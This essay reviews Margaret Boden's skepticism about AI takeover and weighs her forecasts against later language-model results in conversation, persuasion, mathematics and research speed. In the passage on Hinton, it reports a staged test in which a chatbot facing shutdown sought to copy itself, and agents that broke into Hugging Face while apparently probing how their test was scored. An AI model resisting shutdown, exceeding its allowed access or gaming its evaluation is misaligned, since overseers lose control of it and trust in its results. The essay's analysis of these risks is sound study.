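In 2018 Boden began to stress a different reason for not fearing a takeover, which was that robots wouldn't want to take over. She told the British Academy that they wouldn't be intelligent enough, and then added, "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do."

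Boden's *Robot says* (2018), an Aeon essay based on a lecture she gave at Cambridge that June, makes the argument at length. It opens with Henry James's novella *The Beast in the Jungle*, whose hero finally learns that he is set apart because nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden writes that nothing matters to an AI system. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarises her reasons. Living creatures must find food, warmth and shelter to survive, and bodily mechanisms, including hormones, drive them to do so. A machine gets its goals from people and feels no satisfaction when it achieves them.

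David Silbersweig, a psychiatrist, told the institute that Boden was right about the contrast but went too far in saying that machines could never have such feelings. If experience depends on how a complex system works, he said, something that isn't human might have a version of it, though this would be hard to check. Boden is more cautious on this point in her book than in her essay, since the book leaves open whether a computer could have experiences.

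A bigger problem with the argument is that a machine doesn't need feelings to do harm. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a reply on a philosophy blog, points out that learning systems already meet their goals in ways nobody intended. A self-driving car whose goal is to avoid collisions might force everyone else off the road. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. A commenter on the post borrowed the comparison, writing that a submarine can still sink your boat even if people refuse to call what it does swimming.

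Boden's own example of the simulated nursemaid supports this reply, because she says the program serves the function of anxiety without feeling any. Similarly, a program could protect itself or gather resources because its goal required it, without caring what happened.

She partly conceded Russell's point in the British Academy interview. She said that robots wouldn't turn around and want things that people don't, but added that in solving the problems people set them, they "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". This leaves her argument about wanting with little force. It counts against a robot that rebels out of ambition or resentment, but Bostrom's scenario never included one.

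Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes much further in the other direction. He told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. He had described a test in which a chatbot faced shutdown, and had concluded that such systems want to survive as people do. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that the shutdown would prevent this, and explained how it could copy itself elsewhere. The test is therefore poor evidence of a survival instinct, though it shows how an ordinary goal can lead to the same behaviour. A less staged case also points to an ordinary goal. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging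 Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

Some writers accept that machines don't care and conclude that the danger comes from people. Harvey (2024) argues that engineers have built AI as tools with no motives, so any blame for existential risk belongs to the human users. Velcro City is more worried about the designers, who build their unexamined priorities into systems that have no priorities themselves. Both may be right about blame, but knowing whom to blame doesn't make an accident less likely.

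### Reviews and later assessments

Most reviewers accepted Boden's skepticism, and some overstated it. Physics World's *An artificial threat?* (2016) called the last chapter insightful and said she argues that the Singularity is "effectively never going to happen in practice". In the book, Boden claims only that it is unlikely.

*AI, its nature and future*, a review of the book in the journal Information Research, was more dismissive of the Singularity than Boden was. The reviewer wrote that inferring superhuman AI from Moore's Law is like inferring from population growth that the continents will expand to make room. The comparison is unfair, because computing power helps to produce capable AI, whereas people don't produce land. The reviewer also thought that faster computers could bring no advantage until researchers had solved every remaining problem, down to the function of each neuron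 in the brain, but the deep learning systems in Boden's book had already benefited from faster computers without those solutions.

Opinions differed more about how readable the book is. Mark Greener of Fortean Times found it accessible even to a complete novice, and Barbara Kiser in Nature called it "a masterclass of a book". The Information Research reviewer found it hugely stimulating but not easy to read. Robert Colvile was harsher in The Spectator's *Dancing with robots* (2016). He said that Boden knew her subject and explained the limits of AI clearly, but that the technical parts were very hard for general readers to follow and that she used too many brackets. He recommended Luke Dormehl's *Thinking Machines* instead. The bookseller Abbey's quotes the favourable part of his review. Autonomous State's *AI*, a blog review from 2018, compared Boden's style to Marmite, which people either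 love or hate, and preferred a longer history by Nils Nilsson. The reviewer still found her forecasts refreshingly grounded and thought that historians would value the book.

The most philosophical criticism came later, in Murphy's (2024) *Margaret Boden on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Consciousness*. Murphy objects to the idea that the right behaviour or the right virtual machine guarantees consciousness, which he considers a crude behaviourism. But in the passage he quotes, Boden is describing the views of Daniel Dennett and Aaron Sloman. The charge of behaviourism is also doubtful, because a virtual machine runs inside a system, and two systems could behave alike while running different ones. Murphy makes a better point when he quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who says that nobody knows how far the physical material can change before the mind's capacities change too. If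 the fine structure of neurons matters, human-level AI may be impossible on ordinary computers, and Boden's claim that it is "possible in principle" would need more defence than she gives it.

Boden's reputation rests mainly on other books. The New York Times credited her with "prescient insights" into what AI could and couldn't do, but the extract on Slashdot lists *The Creative Mind* and *Mind as Machine* as her most notable books. Joanna Bryson, who had worked with her on the 2010 robotics principles, wrote her obituary in Nature, with a headline about Boden's exploration of how machines might emulate human imagination. One Slashdot commenter, who had worked on AI in the 1980s and had recently returned to it, had never heard of her, and neither had the colleagues he asked. But in March 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommended the Aeon essay as very relevant to current AI,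 although Boden had written it before large language models (networks trained to predict text) became widely used.

A year after Boden's death, the science writer Philip Ball reassessed her in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious* (The New World, 2026). He says *Mind as Machine* anticipated much of today's debate, but he doesn't discuss the 2016 book. He wonders whether she would be dismayed to hear company heads and scientists casually suggest machines are conscious. Ball sides with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who spoke at a Sussex conference that followed a symposium in her memory. Seth argues that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of, and that living things have a stake in staying alive.

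The second half of that is close to Boden's essay about machines that don't care, but the first half conflicts with her view of the mind as a virtual machine that other hardware could run. Hinton's confidence might well have dismayed her, but she thought nobody was yet in a position to deny machine consciousness either, so she would probably also have objected to Ball's headline.

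## How the claims look after large language models

Large language models are the hardest test yet of Boden's forecast. Their developers cut an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually follows, so the loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training program adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose answers a program can check.

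None of this needs a theory of the mind. Nobody tells the model that young couples get distracted, but people have written many stories in which couples do, and a model that picks up the pattern will predict those stories better. The semantic web that Boden thought was missing still hasn't arrived on the scale its supporters hoped for, but language models learn from ordinary web pages without its labels.

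Most of these models use the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a year after Boden's book. When a transformer processes token *i*, it gives each earlier token *j* a weight proportional to

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the two tokens. Tokens with high weights have more influence on the result. Training determines how the network computes the lists, so the model learns which words bear on which. This is much cruder than relevance in Boden's sense, but it is an idea about learning, with no psychology in it.

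More computing power also did more than Boden expected. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 11 percent across many orders of magnitude. A defender of Boden could rightly reply that the training text already contains human judgments of relevance, but this explains why the builders didn't need a theory to supply them.

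### Conversation and relevance

Boden argues that machines will keep handling language badly as long as they lack a human sense of relevance (pp. 58, 64–67, 74). In her chapter on language, she asks whether AI can *appear* to understand and leaves the question of real understanding for later, so performance is a fair test of her claim.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the best-known Turing test, first released in 2025. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time, then had to say after five minutes which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, so they were right only 27 percent of the time. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 percent of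 the time after five minutes. A separate run with 15-minute conversations confirmed the result. Kurzweil's forecast of a pass by 2029 therefore looks good, although his own bet requires two-hour interviews.

GPT-4.5 managed this only when the researchers told it what sort of person to play. Without that instruction, its score fell to 36 percent. Bergen said the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. Boden's point still partly holds, because knowing what a situation calls for is part of relevance. But the test is a poor measure of conversation in general. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, as the human 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 21 percent of the time, although GPT-4o is fluent and ELIZA can't hold an intelligent conversation.

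Persuasion is a better test, since a persuader has to find considerations that matter to someone else. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy. Listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

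Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. But a tie at equal length still counts against Boden's claim, because a system that couldn't tell which arguments were relevant would waste its 50 words on irrelevant ones. The study doesn't show how far the AI tailored its arguments to each listener, and well-chosen facts might persuade many people without tailoring.

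Language models had already passed older tests of common sense. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to say what "it" is. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer but not the grammar. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues reported that language models had scored above 90 percent on these schemas, and argued that the models still lacked reliable common sense. They were probably right about the models of the time, but the schemas had been designed so that a machine would need common sense to pass.

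Boden's claim has failed as a forecast of what machines could do with language. Her more confident 2018 prediction, that a rich and subtle conversation about human concerns was "sheer fantasy", has also failed, unless being "rich and subtle" requires that the machine really care.

### Exact reasoning

Boden thought neural networks were poor at precise, step-by-step reasoning, so she expected general intelligence to need hybrid systems that combine them with symbolic AI (pp. 50–51, 79, 89).

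In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which a player colours a set of points from a fixed list of colours. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules to all the others, and trying a different first colour if it reaches a contradiction. This method can fail if even a few rules conflict with the rest, because a mistake at one point spreads to others. The conjecture is that for any small ε and δ, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than δ. For example, ε and δ could both be 0.01, so that some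 colouring obeys at least 99 percent of the rules in the first puzzle and none obeys more than 1 percent in the second.

Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference. The proof was one of hundreds of results released that day. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The claim that networks can't reason exactly has plainly failed.

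Boden's claim about hybrids is harder to judge. Lean is the kind of symbolic system she had in mind, and it does what she thought symbolic AI was good at. But she expected the symbolic part to supply the reasoning, whereas in systems that use Lean, the neural network writes the proof and Lean checks it.

Recent results suggest that networks can also do mathematics without the checker. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, and a second system for geometry. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary prose. Many of the October results also have no Lean version, and the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those "could have issues". Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文*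 (2026) reports that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 manuscripts and patch 14 others the next day.

Boden would have expected a network to make errors like a wrong sign, which proof checkers are designed to catch. But human mathematicians get signs wrong too. Developers also use automatic checkers during training to reward correct answers, so even a model that works alone may be accurate partly because of symbolic programs. It is therefore undecided whether general intelligence needs a hybrid, and the answer may depend on whether a network trained with a checker counts as one.

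### New ideas

On creativity, Boden doubted that computers could tell which combinations of ideas were relevant and which new ideas were valuable (pp. 69–71).

Mathematics offers a good example of combination. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model and noted that it drew on ideas from a distant field. The model found this connection, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

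The Unique Games proof is closer to a change of rules. Proofs in this area rely on writing a solution in a highly redundant code, so that checking a few places at random will probably reveal an error. Researchers had relied on a few familiar codes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". But Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students had also used a new code of their own, to prove a weaker, related statement, according to Huxiu. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that they were writing up the work at a normal pace until Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11. They posted 95 pages three days later.

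Humans had chosen both problems, and logic determined whether a solution was correct. The models didn't have to judge whether the conjectures were interesting, because Erdős and Khot had already done so. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in some cases algorithms now formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. Even so, a program can generate true statements forever, and most of them will interest no one.

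Moshkovitz's other remarks suggest that the difficulty is real. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing". Mathematicians want a proof to establish that something is true and to explain why. The model met the first standard, which a program can check, but not the second, which only readers can judge. So Boden's doubt that AI could find valuable combinations has proved wrong in mathematics, at least where someone has posed the question. Her point about judging value still stands, though better training on readers' opinions might remove the faults Moshkovitz found.

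### Seeing and handling things

Boden claims that naming the things in a picture is only a small part of seeing a scene as people do (pp. 39–42). Computers have improved greatly at reading diagrams. Wang, Xia and colleagues collected charts from scientific papers for *CharXiv* (2024) and asked questions that required reasoning about them. People got 80.5 percent right and the best model 47.1 percent. In November 2025 Google reported 81.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

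Charts, however, are flat and drawn to be understood. *Thinking in Space* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) used videos of rooms and asked about distances, directions and routes. People averaged 79 percent and the best model about 45 percent. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about AI in December 2026. But it does show that models' spatial understanding lagged behind their language ability when they could already discuss almost any subject.

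Handling objects is harder still, and cloth is a standard test because it never lies the same way twice. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) that its robots could fold unfamiliar laundry in a home new to them and make espresso drinks for a whole working day. The company trained its network on demonstrations, without giving it a theory of cloth, then let it improve through practice and human corrections. This further training more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks.

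But a robot that folds shirts well is still far from able to run a household. Language models' main advantage was the written record of what people think, and people have left no comparable record of touch and movement for robots to learn from. This may only mean that robots will take longer. Boden's claim is undecided for scenes and objects, though it was already failing for diagrams in 2025.

### Money

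Boden doubted that anyone would pay for AGI (p. 154). She wrote that governments were spending heavily on simulating brains, but that building an artificial mind would cost even more. The Human Brain Project, a European programme launched in 2013, had a planned budget of about £1 billion over ten years.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026" (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At $1.1 billion a day, they spent the equivalent of the Human Brain Project's ten-year budget every day or two. This comparison overstates spending on AI research, because the money pays for data centres that also run ordinary online services, and most of the AI computing serves customers. But even a hundredth of the total would be about three times the project's whole budget.

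Boden's argument about funding is her clearest failure. She was probably right that nobody would pay for decades of psychology in the hope of a machine at the end. But companies could sell partly successful systems and raise more money on the prospect of better ones. Her argument about funding depended on her argument about theory, and companies turned out not to need the theory to build a useful product.

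### From human-level to superhuman AI

Evidence from 2026 makes it easier to believe that an intelligence explosion could start before AGI. A system that proves the Unique Games Conjecture is better at mathematics than nearly everyone, while robots are still learning housework, and AI research may be more like mathematics than housework.

There is some evidence that AI has been improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict the company's own code. From these data the evaluator METR calculated, in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because each further 11 percent cut takes ten times as much computation and is taken from a smaller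 loss. Better methods are therefore a likelier explanation than extra chips alone.

METR's figure doesn't show whether people or AI found the methods. If people did, the figure reflects a good year of ordinary research. If AI did much of the work, then in Bostrom's terms the system has begun to supply the effort that goes into improving it. Even then, an intelligence explosion requires that the next improvement not be much harder than the last, and less than a year of faster progress at one company can't establish that.

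Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

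The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Simple arithmetic shows how two informed people can differ so much. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work in a research project a hundred times faster, while the other 10 percent, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.10 + 0.90/100 = 0.109 of the original time, which is only about nine times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster. Proofs have few such delays, but AI research needs large experiments on expensive chips. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how far AI can reduce the need for experiments,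 by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. Nobody knows that yet, so Boden's conclusion about superhuman AI remains undecided. But a forecast of 2040 from the more cautious side is far from her 2015 message that anyone expecting AGI within a century would be disappointed.

### Today's skeptics

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor now hold the most developed skeptical position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, courts and banks also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, because a system that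 is usually right can still be too unreliable to use where mistakes could do serious harm.

In a later essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they deny that any threshold of ability would bring sudden economic effects. They also clarify in their *Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (September 2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

These reasons are almost the reverse of Boden's. She thought AGI would matter enormously but that nobody was likely to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a machine had passed every test in her book and still expect its effects to arrive slowly. The proofs of 2026 therefore weaken their position much less than hers. A proof requires no customers, regulators or new buildings, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that mathematics should have the fewest delays. The Danish study of chatbots, pay and hours also fits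 their view.

They made one prediction that is easier to test, which is that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings cast doubt on it but don't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't against one's interests, and someone who gives to Save the Children loses money but may be glad to have given it.

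A more serious weakness is that slow adoption slows change less in AI research than in the rest of the economy. AI companies use their own models as soon as the models work, and they need nobody's permission to rewrite their training code. If the intelligence explosion begins inside a few laboratories, the caution of hospitals and banks won't delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to base their argument on the cost of experiments, or on the limits to what even a very intelligent system can do in a world it doesn't control.

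The psychologist Gary Marcus is closer to Boden. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he argued that robust intelligence needs hybrid systems with built-in knowledge and explicit models of the world. His case has the same main weakness as hers, because it depends on a list of things networks do badly, and that list has been getting shorter. Skeptics who argue from slow adoption or costly experiments don't have this problem, because better models alone don't make institutions change faster or experiments cheaper.
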